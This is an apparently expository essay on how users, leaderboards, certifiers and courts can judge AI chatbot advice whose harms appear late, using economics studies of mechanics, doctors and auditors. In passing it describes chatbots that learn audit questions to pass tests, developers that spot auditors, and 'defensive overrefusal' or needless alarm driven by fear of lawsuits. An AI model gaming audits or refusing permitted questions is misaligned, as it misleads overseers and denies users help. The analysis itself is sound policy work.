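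Company names outlast model versions, so a user harmed by an old model may distrust everything its developer makes. But the developer can reply that the new model no longer gives such advice, a claim most users cannot check. And because the model learns from what the developer rewards, losing customers improves its advice only if the developer works out why they left and changes the training.

### When bad treatment looks like success

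Until customers discover a failure, they may mistake it for good work. In *Addictive Treatment*, Jelnov (2025) models a doctor who cannot find a safe painkiller and prescribes an extra dose of a weaker one. The pain goes away, but the patient may become addicted.

In the model, a patient can visit a doctor twice. A competent doctor's treatment usually works. An incompetent doctor can offer an honest treatment, which rarely works, or a harmful one, which always seems to work at first. The harm appears only after the second visit, too late to affect whether the patient returns. In one of Jelnov's examples, 40 percent of doctors are competent and their treatment works 90 percent of the time, while an incompetent doctor's honest treatment works 15 percent of the time. The table shows the percent probability that the doctor is competent, given the result of the first visit.

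| Result of first visit | If incompetent doctors are honest | If they all cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment seems to work | 80 | 37.5 |
| Treatment fails | 7 | 100 |

When every incompetent doctor cheats, only competent doctors have visible failures, so a visible failure proves that a doctor is competent. A success slightly lowers the probability that the doctor is competent, from 40 to 37.5 percent. After the same success, a patient who does not suspect cheating would put that probability at 80 percent and recommend the doctor to friends.

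Jelnov concludes from this that the possibility of cheating can increase trade and make people better off overall, because patients who know about the cheating have a reason to return even after a failed treatment. In the example, relief is worth 3.5 per visit and the later harm takes away only 0.7. If the harm took away 1 and prices stayed the same, patients who understood the game would not return after an apparent success. With more visits, a doctor who never failed would look suspicious, so cheats would have to be honest some of the time.

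The reassuring answer to the woman with the headache is like the extra dose. She feels better, nothing bad happens that week, and she comes to trust the chatbot. Her relief is little evidence that the answer was right, but she would need to know how often chatbots wrongly reassure people to see that.

### When honest advisers protect their reputation

Concern for reputation can make a good adviser give worse advice. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) shows this with a model of a mechanic who serves one driver after another. Half of the cars need a tune-up and half need a new engine. A bad mechanic always replaces the engine, while a good one wants what the driver wants. Later drivers can see which repairs the mechanic has made but not whether the cars needed them.

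Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to the driver, the wrong one is worth −2, and 10 percent of mechanics are bad. If good mechanics are honest, each engine replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad.

| Engines replaced in a row | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the mechanic is bad | 10% | 18% | 31% | 47% | 64% | 78% |

Drivers stay away once this probability exceeds two thirds, which happens after five engine replacements in a row. Suppose a good mechanic has replaced four engines that needed replacing, and the next car needs a new engine too. Replacing it would drive away all future customers. A tune-up would be wrong for this driver, but it would prove that the mechanic is not the bad kind. A mechanic who cares enough about future customers chooses the tune-up.

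Drivers can foresee that after replacing four engines, even a good mechanic will give every car a tune-up. That is the right repair only half the time, so no driver will hire the mechanic. Replacing a fourth engine would therefore end the business, so a good mechanic will avoid doing it. The same reasoning then applies to the third engine, the second and the first, until nobody hires the mechanic even at the start. *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives this proof for the case where drivers always hire a mechanic they know to be good. Without that assumption, some trade is possible, but a very patient mechanic still gains almost nothing from it.

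*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) extends the result to other kinds of advice. The result requires that clients can stay away and that good advice sometimes looks like a bad adviser's. For example, an honest stockbroker may announce bad times in a good year to avoid being taken for one who always announces good times. Letting later customers see how earlier repairs turned out solves the problem only if that information is perfectly accurate. The problem disappears if enough mechanics are honest regardless of their reputation. Ely and Välimäki find that it can also be avoided when customers have long-term interests too.

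Forgetting the past does not solve the problem. According to *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory*, if drivers see only a mechanic's most recent repairs, the mechanic is no longer tempted to mislead them, but only because they never learn enough to change their decisions. Users who start afresh with each model version may be in a similar position.

An AI developer could face the same temptation as the mechanic. After the GPT-4o episode, a developer known for flattery might train its next model to disagree more often, even with users who are right. Another developer, afraid of headlines about a missed brain haemorrhage, might train its model to send everyone with a headache to hospital. Unnecessary hospital visits are less likely to make the news, because the patients go home well.

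It is unclear how often this happens. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe laboratory experiments by Grosskopf and Sarin in which reputation did hardly any harm but also helped less than theory implies. Chatbot users also see the whole explanation, which may help them tell honest disagreement from disagreement meant to look independent.

In some models, reputation does motivate firms to maintain quality. Wolitzky describes one in which a firm's quality depends on its past investment and customers learn about that quality only through breakdowns. A firm with a good name keeps investing because it has the most to lose from a single breakdown. A leading AI developer may have the same motive, provided that its failures are as visible as a car breaking down.

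### Garages

In a 2012 study, the economist Henry Schneider tested whether mechanics treat customers better when they hope to see them again. He visited garages undercover, sometimes saying he was new in town and looking for a reliable garage, and sometimes saying he was leaving. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that which story he told made no detectable difference to overtreatment or undertreatment, both of which were common. But the prospect of repeat business lowered the average diagnosis fee by about 37 percent. Customers notice a fee more easily than an unnecessary repair, so a mechanic who wants them back has more reason to cut the fee.

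The garages had plenty of room to improve. Schneider's car had a loose battery cable and too little coolant, which can ruin an engine. According to figures from the journalist David Leonhardt, quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Problem LXVII in the Marketization of Health Care*, 27 of 40 garages found the loose cable, but only 11 mentioned the coolant. Ten recommended expensive repairs that the car plainly did not need. A driver whose car started again would have had no reason to complain about the coolant until the engine overheated.

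Customers respond strongly to results they can see. Hubbard (2001), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, studied vehicle emission inspections in California. Drivers were 30 percent more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Firms' failure rates among all their customers also affected demand. Reputation is powerful here, but it rewards inspectors for leniency because drivers choose the inspector and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say.

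Evidence from online reviews is more hopeful. Kerschbamer and colleagues loosened the memory modules in laptops and had undercover customers take the laptops to 58 computer repair shops in Berlin. Every shop fixed the fault, which only required pushing the modules back in. Shops rated below the median charged 59.52 euros on average, while those above it charged 43.48 euros. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in the expected direction about one time in twenty.

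The repair shops' reviewers could not have known whether they had overpaid for unnecessary work. Research assistants coded thousands of the reviews, and friendliness and whether the repair had succeeded mattered most for star ratings. Friendly, successful shops apparently also tended to be more honest about things the customer could not see.

Fake reviews can spoil this signal. Yelp separates reviews it considers reliable from the rest, and it recommended only 23 percent of the Berlin shops' reviews. More positive reviews went with lower repair prices in the recommended group but with higher prices in the other group. A customer who counted both groups together would have lost much of the information.

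### Doctors and professors

The best-known warning about ratings comes from a medical study, *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012), which used an American survey of 51,946 adults who had seen a doctor. Patients rated their care overall and said how often their doctors listened, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them. The researchers compared the most satisfied quarter of patients with the least satisfied quarter, adjusting for age, income, insurance, health and earlier medical care.

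In the following year, the most satisfied patients spent 9 percent more on health care and were more likely to be admitted to hospital, though they seemed to visit emergency departments slightly less. The researchers also had death records for 36,428 of the patients, covering an average of 3.9 years. Among these patients, the most satisfied quarter had a 26 percent higher risk of dying, with a plausible range of 5 to 53 percent.

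Fenton and colleagues suggest that some doctors please patients by agreeing to unnecessary tests and drugs, which can harm those patients. They cite evidence that doctors whose pay depends more on patient satisfaction are more likely to order advanced scans for acute back pain. A developer who trains a chatbot on approval creates a similar incentive.

The deaths may have another explanation. The study was observational, and seriously ill patients may be more satisfied because they depend more on their doctors and feel more grateful to them. The researchers tried to rule this out by excluding patients in poor health with several chronic diseases, and the difference in risk grew to 44 percent. But a survey cannot record every illness. Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012), in *Satisfied to Death*, proposed several methodological reasons why the link might be spurious.

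Later evidence also casts doubt on unnecessary treatment as the cause. *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings* compared patients grouped by primary care doctor. Groups that received more low-value care did not give better ratings. They reported more appointments running late, perhaps because disorganised practices order more wasteful tests. This study was also correlational, so it weakens the explanation without disproving it.

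In hospitals, higher patient satisfaction is often associated with better results. *Elements of patient satisfaction* reports that patients who were happier with their inpatient care and discharge planning had a lower risk of returning within 30 days. According to *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings*, Tsai and colleagues found that major surgery at highly rated hospitals cost Medicare $2,698 less per patient over 30 days, partly because fewer patients were readmitted.

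These findings need not conflict with Fenton's. A patient can tell whether a nurse explained which pills to take at home, and a muddled explanation can bring that patient back to the hospital within weeks. It is much harder to judge whether a prescription will shorten someone's life several years later. The hospital studies support using ratings for quick results that depend on things patients can observe, but do not show that they work for slow ones.

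Education provides a cleaner test. The US Air Force Academy randomly assigns students to professors and uses the same syllabus and exams in all sections of a course. Students must then take more advanced courses, where their grades show how well the first course prepared them. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, found that student evaluations predicted grades in the professor's own course but were poor predictors of grades in the courses that followed.

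Mathematics professors whose students did well in the first course tended to have students who did worse in later mathematics, science and engineering. Less experienced professors had better early results and worse later ones, possibly because they taught closer to the exam. Orzel notes in *Faculty Evaluation Is Really Complicated* that the negative correlation was small, but a college that promoted professors on early results would still have slightly favored those whose students did worse later.

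The students saw their later grades within a year or two but, like Suzy, could not tell how they would have done with a different professor. The researchers could compare professors because they had the grades of more than 10,000 students.

### Leaderboards built on quick votes

AI models also have public reputations, which leaderboards help form. On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site combines the votes into a ranking. Hiding the names keeps a famous brand from influencing the vote, but the visitor still votes before acting on either answer.

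Suppose that, in the headache example, one model always gives the reassuring answer, another always gives the cautious one, and voters do not think of the risk. The reassuring model wins 60 percent of the votes. That puts it about 70 points ahead on the scale used for chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means winning ten times as often as the opponent. Voters who knew the true values would put it about 280 points behind.

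That gap applies only to questions about headaches. If they make up one prompt in 100 and the models are otherwise equal, the reassuring model leads by less than one point overall. Even if voters knew exactly how the advice would turn out, it would trail by only two or three points. A serious fault in one kind of advice would therefore barely change a model's score on a general leaderboard.

Ratings in the Berlin reviews tracked honesty, which customers could not observe, because the friendlier shops also happened to be more honest. A pleasant manner may be a weaker sign of sound advice among chatbots than among repair shops, because a developer can train a model to be friendly without making it more honest, and a leaderboard gives the developer a reason to do so. At Meta, training on hearts made the chatbot more cheerful while its helpfulness scores fell.

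To measure delayed results, a leaderboard's operators would have to survey the same voters again after they had acted on the advice. Like developers, they would lose contact with some users, and some model versions would be retired before the results were known.

### Pooling reports from many users

Because a chatbot reaches many people, a single mistake can also produce many reports. Suppose each harmed customer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of tracing the harm to the advice and reporting it. A garage that harms ten customers has about a 1 percent chance of being reported at all. When a chatbot harms 10,000 people with the same mistake, about ten reports would follow on average.

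This strengthens deterrence by raising q from 0.01 to almost 1, assuming somebody acts on the reports. With the earlier values of d and v, the threat to the garage outweighs a gain of up to 0.19 if its failure comes out after a month. The threat to the chatbot outweighs a gain of up to 5.8 even if its failure takes two years to come out. Scale can therefore make up for a long delay, but only if the reports reach someone who can see them together.

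A developer can detect a harm from complaints even when users don't know what caused it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has 200 complaints from people who had asked about salt substitutes, and 12 of them (6 percent) mention confusion or hallucinations. Among 20,000 complaints about other health advice, 100 (0.5 percent) do. That difference should prompt someone to read the 12 conversations. Each of those users might have blamed something else, as the man with bromide poisoning blamed his neighbour. Drug regulators look for unexpected side effects in much the same way.

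The method works best for unusual harms. Hallucinations stand out among complaints about salt, but the harm from a late diagnosis looks like the illness itself, so Suzy sees nothing to report. The number of complaints also depends on publicity. A news story about bromide would bring in more complaints even if the advice stayed the same, and a popular model will attract more than an obscure one. Calculating a complaint rate also requires knowing how many people received the advice. The developer can count the relevant conversations, but outsiders usually cannot.

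Public archives such as the AI Incident Database collect reports of harm involving AI, largely from news coverage. They can warn developers about failures that have already harmed another company's users. But they will contain more dramatic cases than small losses spread over many people, and press reports rarely include the full conversation or the exact model version. The published account of the bromide case included neither, so readers could not tell whether a later model had the same fault. A useful complaint system would store the conversation, the model version and the outcome together.

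Developers are in the best position to build such a system, but publishing the results could hurt their reputations. A developer that invites complaints and releases 500 of them may look more dangerous than a rival that never asked for any. Users could compare the two fairly only if both collected complaints in the same way and published how many people had asked for the kind of advice the complaints were about.

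## Can certifiers or courts check what users cannot?

People who cannot judge advice themselves can rely on a certifier to examine a chatbot before it harms anyone, or on a court to make the developer pay afterwards. Certifiers can find bad answers that users would miss, but reports on the main schemes of late 2026 mention no duty to find out what happened to users. Liability works best in theory and in the laboratory, but in a real court someone must prove that the advice caused the harm.

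### What a certifier can check

A certifier can look at how the developer works, at the chatbot's answers to test questions, or at what happened to its users.

| What the certifier checks | How this might work for pension advice | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Ask whether the developer updates the model when Medicare rules change | Bad advice from a careful developer |
| Test cases | Pose as retirees whose best claiming age an actuary has already worked out | Problems nobody thought to test |
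| Outcomes | Compare the incomes of people who received advice from different versions at random | Losses that come after the study ends |

Only outcome data show delayed harm directly, but checking the process can still prevent it when people already know which practices are dangerous. For example, diners who fall ill can rarely tell which meal made them sick. In 1998 Los Angeles County made restaurants display their hygiene grades. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reports that hospital admissions for food-borne illness then fell by 20 percent, largely because restaurants and home cooks became more hygienic. Inspectors did not have to trace illnesses to particular restaurants, because dirty kitchens were already known to cause food poisoning. There is far less evidence about which AI training practices lead to bad pension advice.

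Test cases use the undercover method that economists used on taxis and computer repair shops. The auditor writes a question with a known right answer, asks it as an ordinary user would and checks the reply. Testing chatbots this way is much cheaper than testing dentists. An auditor can ask Suzy's question a thousand times, changing only her spouse's health, and see whether the chatbot asks about it and adjusts the claiming age it recommends.

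The auditor has to look like any other customer. Dranove and Jin write that many local motor vehicle departments test vehicle emission inspectors anonymously, because lenient inspectors win more business. An AI developer could recognise an auditor by the account or by many similar questions, so a good audit would need to use ordinary accounts and word its questions differently each time.

A test case can cover only a harm that somebody already understands. Few auditors would have thought to ask a chatbot what to use instead of table salt before the bromide case, though any auditor can ask that now.

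Hospital ratings illustrate how hard it is to certify outcomes. When Medicare compared hospitals' death rates, deaths were so rare that only 3 percent of hospitals stood out as clearly better or worse. Some outcomes also take a long time to appear. Dranove and Jin mention incontinence after prostate treatment, which can continue for months or years, and primary school teachers' effect on pupils, which may not show until the pupils reach high school.

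Publishing outcomes can also change who gets help. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after heart surgery. The states adjusted the rates imperfectly for how ill the patients were, so hospitals had a reason to turn away the sickest. A national study that Dranove and Jin cite found that hospitals selected their patients and that sicker patients fared worse. A chatbot rated on its users' health could improve its score by refusing to answer people who sound ill. The certifier could remove much of that advantage by counting everyone who asked, including those the chatbot turned away.

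### How much a certifier reveals

In theory, developers of good chatbots should volunteer for tests, leaving the others little choice but to follow. Suppose three chatbots are worth 9, 6 and 3 to users. Users cannot tell them apart, so they value each at the average, 6. The developer of the best one gains by publishing its score. Users then value the other two at 4.5, so the developer of the middle one gains by publishing too. Users can then infer that the remaining chatbot is the worst, even if its developer publishes nothing.

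Sellers sometimes disclose a product's quality voluntarily because buyers would otherwise assume the worst. Economists call this unraveling, and it often fails. Before American law required nutrition labels, many makers of fattier salad dressings did not disclose the fat content. The fattiest dressings lost sales once labels became compulsory, so shoppers had evidently not assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles.

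The certifier may also prefer to reveal very little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that in some markets a certifier with no competitors earns the most by revealing only whether a product meets a minimum standard. Suppose the values of products to buyers are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the certifier gives the same certificate to every product worth more than 0. Buyers assume that a product without a certificate is worthless, and pay 50, the average value, for a product with one. Every seller is then willing to pay nearly 50 for a certificate, even though buyers learn almost nothing from it.

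If the certifier published exact scores, it would earn an average of 12.5 per seller instead of nearly 50. Sellers of poor products would skip the test, and buyers would value each untested product at the average for untested products. The most profitable fee would be 25, which only the better half of sellers would pay.

In Lizzeri's model, competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. But DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, find that pass-or-fail certificates are likely to dominate when sellers choose the test, and that a public planner could do better by raising the standard. Users might therefore learn little more from a "safety-tested" badge on a chatbot than that the chatbot is not among the worst. Even a certificate that seems uninformative can do some good, since developers have to reach the standard. In *Strategic certification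 and provision of quality*, having a certifier raises quality, though not as much as full information would.

### Who pays, and what gets tested

Companies that issue bonds choose the agency that rates them and pay its fee, which gives the agency a reason to be generous. More competition can make this worse. Dranove and Jin cite a study which found that the growth of Fitch, a third large agency, made corporate bond ratings more favorable to issuers and less informative.

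Developers who shop around for a certifier can distort ratings even if every certifier is honest. Suppose three auditors score the same chatbot, each with an independent error of typically 10 points in either direction. If the developer publishes only the highest score, it will be about 8 points too high on average. A lax certifier does more damage. Websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one, apparently because TRUSTe issued seals without much checking and dubious sites had the most to gain from them.

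Sellers also tailor their work to the test. When American regulators began publishing some measures of nursing-home quality, the homes did not clearly improve on those measures and got worse on the unpublished ones. In Chicago, teachers or administrators cheated on standardised tests in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms a year. An AI developer that learns the auditor's questions can train the model on them. The model's answers might then include a question about a spouse's health whenever someone mentions Social Security, but not when someone asks about a company pension.

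Dranove and Jin find fairly strong evidence from health care and finance that published quality ratings help buyers identify better sellers, but no consensus on whether the benefits of publishing them outweigh the drawbacks.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the firms they audit. Factories there that could pollute heavily must have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year, and they used to choose and pay that auditor themselves. For Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, the state regulator put 233 of 473 factories, chosen at random, under a new system for two years. It made four changes:

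- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched these back-checks earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant. Repeat checks found that 59 percent did. Many auditors probably never took all the samples, because factories paid them less than a proper audit cost.

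| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Average fee per audit, in rupees | 24,000 | 45,000 |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Particulate readings that auditors placed just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that back-checks placed there | 19% | 14% |

The new system reduced false reporting by about 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from better auditors signing up.

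The factories also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the factories. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few very dirty factories under the old system account for part of the average difference, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest 1 percent of readings.

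Duflo and colleagues made the changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses had an effect of their own. Gujarat's government officially adopted the reforms in January 2015, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues.

A public body could copy this system for chatbots by assigning the auditors, paying them from a levy on developers and having a second team repeat a fifth of the test questions. Repeating a question is easier than repeating a pollution reading, as long as the developer keeps the same model version available. But it would only confirm what the chatbot had answered. The second team would still have to know whether the answer was right, whereas the engineering colleges could measure the smoke directly.

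### Auditors and doctors in late 2026

In early December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The auditors are to "monitor model safety", and the companies also have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The agreement is not binding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*).

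The companies are to hire the auditors themselves, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. The accord also seems aimed at larger dangers than bad pension advice. The companies promised a plan for safety controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to the Chinese financial news site 中财网's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026). None of these reports mentions a requirement to follow up with users. An auditor could pass a model that is well protected against hackers but still tells retirees to claim too early.

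Utah is running a scheme that deals with advice more directly. In October 2026 the state approved a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne, for patients who pay from $4.99 a month. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review:

| Patients | What a physician checks |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, before the patient gets it |
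| Up to the 500th | Every prescription, afterwards |
| From then on | A weekly sample |

In a Utah pilot, an AI can prescribe for acne without a doctor, but only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. The pilot lasts one year (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that Utah approved two other pilots alongside it, one for prescription refills and one for care plans in pelvic floor therapy.

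The staged review starts when the least is known about the AI and should catch common mistakes, but it is weaker against rare ones. If the AI makes a dangerous mistake with 1 patient in 1,000, there is a 61 percent chance that the first 500 patients include no such case, and after that most prescriptions go unchecked. The physicians can tell whether they would have prescribed the same cream, but they would need a photograph taken three months later to see whether the acne improved. Because acne often clears up without treatment, the state would also need a comparison group to learn how many patients had needed a prescription at all.

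As announced, the accord and the acne pilot therefore rely on checks of process and individual decisions. Neither is known to require outcome data.

### Will developers pay to prove their quality?

Voluntary certification also has to earn back its cost. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, model two AI companies that each choose between a cheap model and a more reliable one. The reliable model costs more to develop and run, and is slower. Its developer can buy a truthful certificate, but only some users understand it. The average user therefore sees an advantage of

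$$\text{perceived advantage} = \lambda v - \ell$$

where v is what the extra reliability is really worth, λ is the share of users who understand the certificate, and ℓ is the cost of waiting longer for answers. Everyone notices the wait, but only the informed users take the reliability into account.

Suppose the extra reliability is worth 30 to each user, the wait reduces that value by 5, and running the better model costs another 5 per user. Each user who switches to it creates a net gain of 20. If a quarter of users understand the certificate, the perceived advantage is 0.25 × 30 − 5 = 2.5, which is less than the running cost, so the company would earn more with the cheap model. More than a third of users would have to understand the certificate before the better model brought in any extra profit, and that profit would still have to cover the certificate and the development.

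In what Zhang and colleagues call a quality trap, both companies sell the cheap model, although users would be better off if one of them sold the reliable one. A clearer certificate helps by raising λ. A minimum standard would ban the cheap model, which makes sense for medical advice but could be wasteful for birthday poems.

The model assumes that the certifier knows how much harm the better AI prevents. This is reasonable for made-up citations, which anyone can look up. For slow harms, the certifier may know little more than the users. Even a certificate that everybody understands will not help if nobody has measured v.

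### What liability needs

Liability does not depend on users understanding anything in advance. It worked well in the 2011 laboratory experiment, but the experiment's software enforced it, so no customer had to sue.

In the headache example, the reassuring answer earns a rating 0.4 higher than the cautious one and causes an expected loss of 2. Suppose the developer values ratings on the same scale as losses, and courts award each successful claimant her full loss of 40. If a share s of the harmed women win their cases, the reassuring answer costs the developer 2s on average, which outweighs the better rating only if more than 20 percent of them win. If 1 percent win, the award would have to exceed 800, twenty times the loss, to outweigh the better rating, and if none can win, no award is large enough.

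Claims are easiest to win when the loss is clear and the advice is on record. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after his trip. The airline's policy did not allow this. Moffatt had a screenshot, and in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The loss was a late outcome, but Y₀ was easy to establish because the airline had a price for the bereavement fare.

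The bromide patient would have had a harder time, because unless he had kept the conversation, the developer could have argued that he had misread it. Suzy will never file a claim, because she does not know that she has lost anything. Dranove and Jin similarly observe that warranties are common for televisions but almost unheard of for hospital care, since buyers of professional services have trouble judging the quality even afterwards.

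Individual claims can fail even when the developer has certainly caused harm. Suppose a randomised trial establishes that a new version of a chatbot raises the share of users who develop an illness from 1 to 1.5 percent. Of every 15 users who fall ill, 10 would have fallen ill anyway, so the chance that the advice caused any one user's illness is one in three. Civil courts commonly ask whether the claimant's account is more likely than not, so all 15 could lose. A regulator that fined the developer for the total harm would not need to know which five users the advice had injured, but it would still need the trial to establish that total.

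### Why liability can make advice too cautious

Liable sellers in the laboratory rarely overtreated, because they had to pay for the extra treatment themselves. A chatbot developer doesn't pay for the care its chatbot recommends. If the chatbot tells a woman with a headache to go to hospital tonight, she loses an evening and may pay a large bill.

Suppose seeing a doctor this week still leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of the loss of 40, and going to hospital tonight leaves none. The cautious answer then exposes the developer to an expected claim of 0.04, and the hospital answer exposes it to none. If the wasted night leaves her 1 unit worse off than a doctor's appointment would, the hospital answer is worse for her on average. A developer that worried mainly about lawsuits would still prefer it. The chatbot could also refuse to discuss headaches, which Zhang and colleagues call "defensive overrefusal".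 Some people would have been better off with an answer, but nobody sues over one they never got.

User ratings push against the caution that lawsuits encourage, because people dislike refusals and needless alarm. These two pressures won't necessarily balance at the right advice. Neither accounts for slow, untraceable harm, because ratings reflect how users feel during the chat and lawsuits depend on harm that lawyers can prove.

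### Product law and chatbots

The European Union has gone furthest in adapting its product rules. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software and AI systems, and injured people do not have to prove that the producer was at fault (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026, *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*). They still have to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, although courts can presume some of this when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

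Claims under the directive normally expire after ten years, but people whose injuries are slow to appear can have up to 25. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so Suzy could not use it to recover her pension even if she lived in Europe.

It is also unclear when bad advice makes a product defective. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the mistake was in the information and not in the paper. The new directive covers software, which includes chatbots, but a chatbot's user may also be harmed by information, so courts will have to decide whether bad advice counts as a defect in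 the software.

The EU also withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have presumed that AI operators were at fault for a broad range of damage. In the United States, Section 230, a 1996 law, protects online platforms from liability for what other people post. Chatbots learn from other people's text but write the answers themselves, and De Chiara and colleagues describe the law's application to AI as unclear.

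Sometimes AI advice reaches a client through a professional. De Chiara and colleagues model an expert, such as a doctor, who can spend resources checking the AI's recommendation before acting on it. Making the expert liable encourages checking, while making the developer liable encourages investment in accuracy. They find that expert liability is worthwhile only if it leads to checking, and that developer liability works better once the AI is accurate enough to make checking unnecessary. In the model, a more accurate AI can also do harm if experts stop checking when it is still worthwhile.

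Most chatbot users have no such expert. Suzy operates her own chatbot and is the person least able to check it, so by the same reasoning, leaving the loss with her would achieve little.

Zhang and colleagues suggest combining the two remedies by reducing the liability of developers that meet certification or audit requirements. This would give developers a reason to accept audits, even if few users understood the certificates. But it would also weaken the threat of lawsuits over harms the audit did not test for. Legislators could avoid this by limiting the protection to the kinds of advice the auditor examined, and by requiring outcome data before extending it to slow harms.
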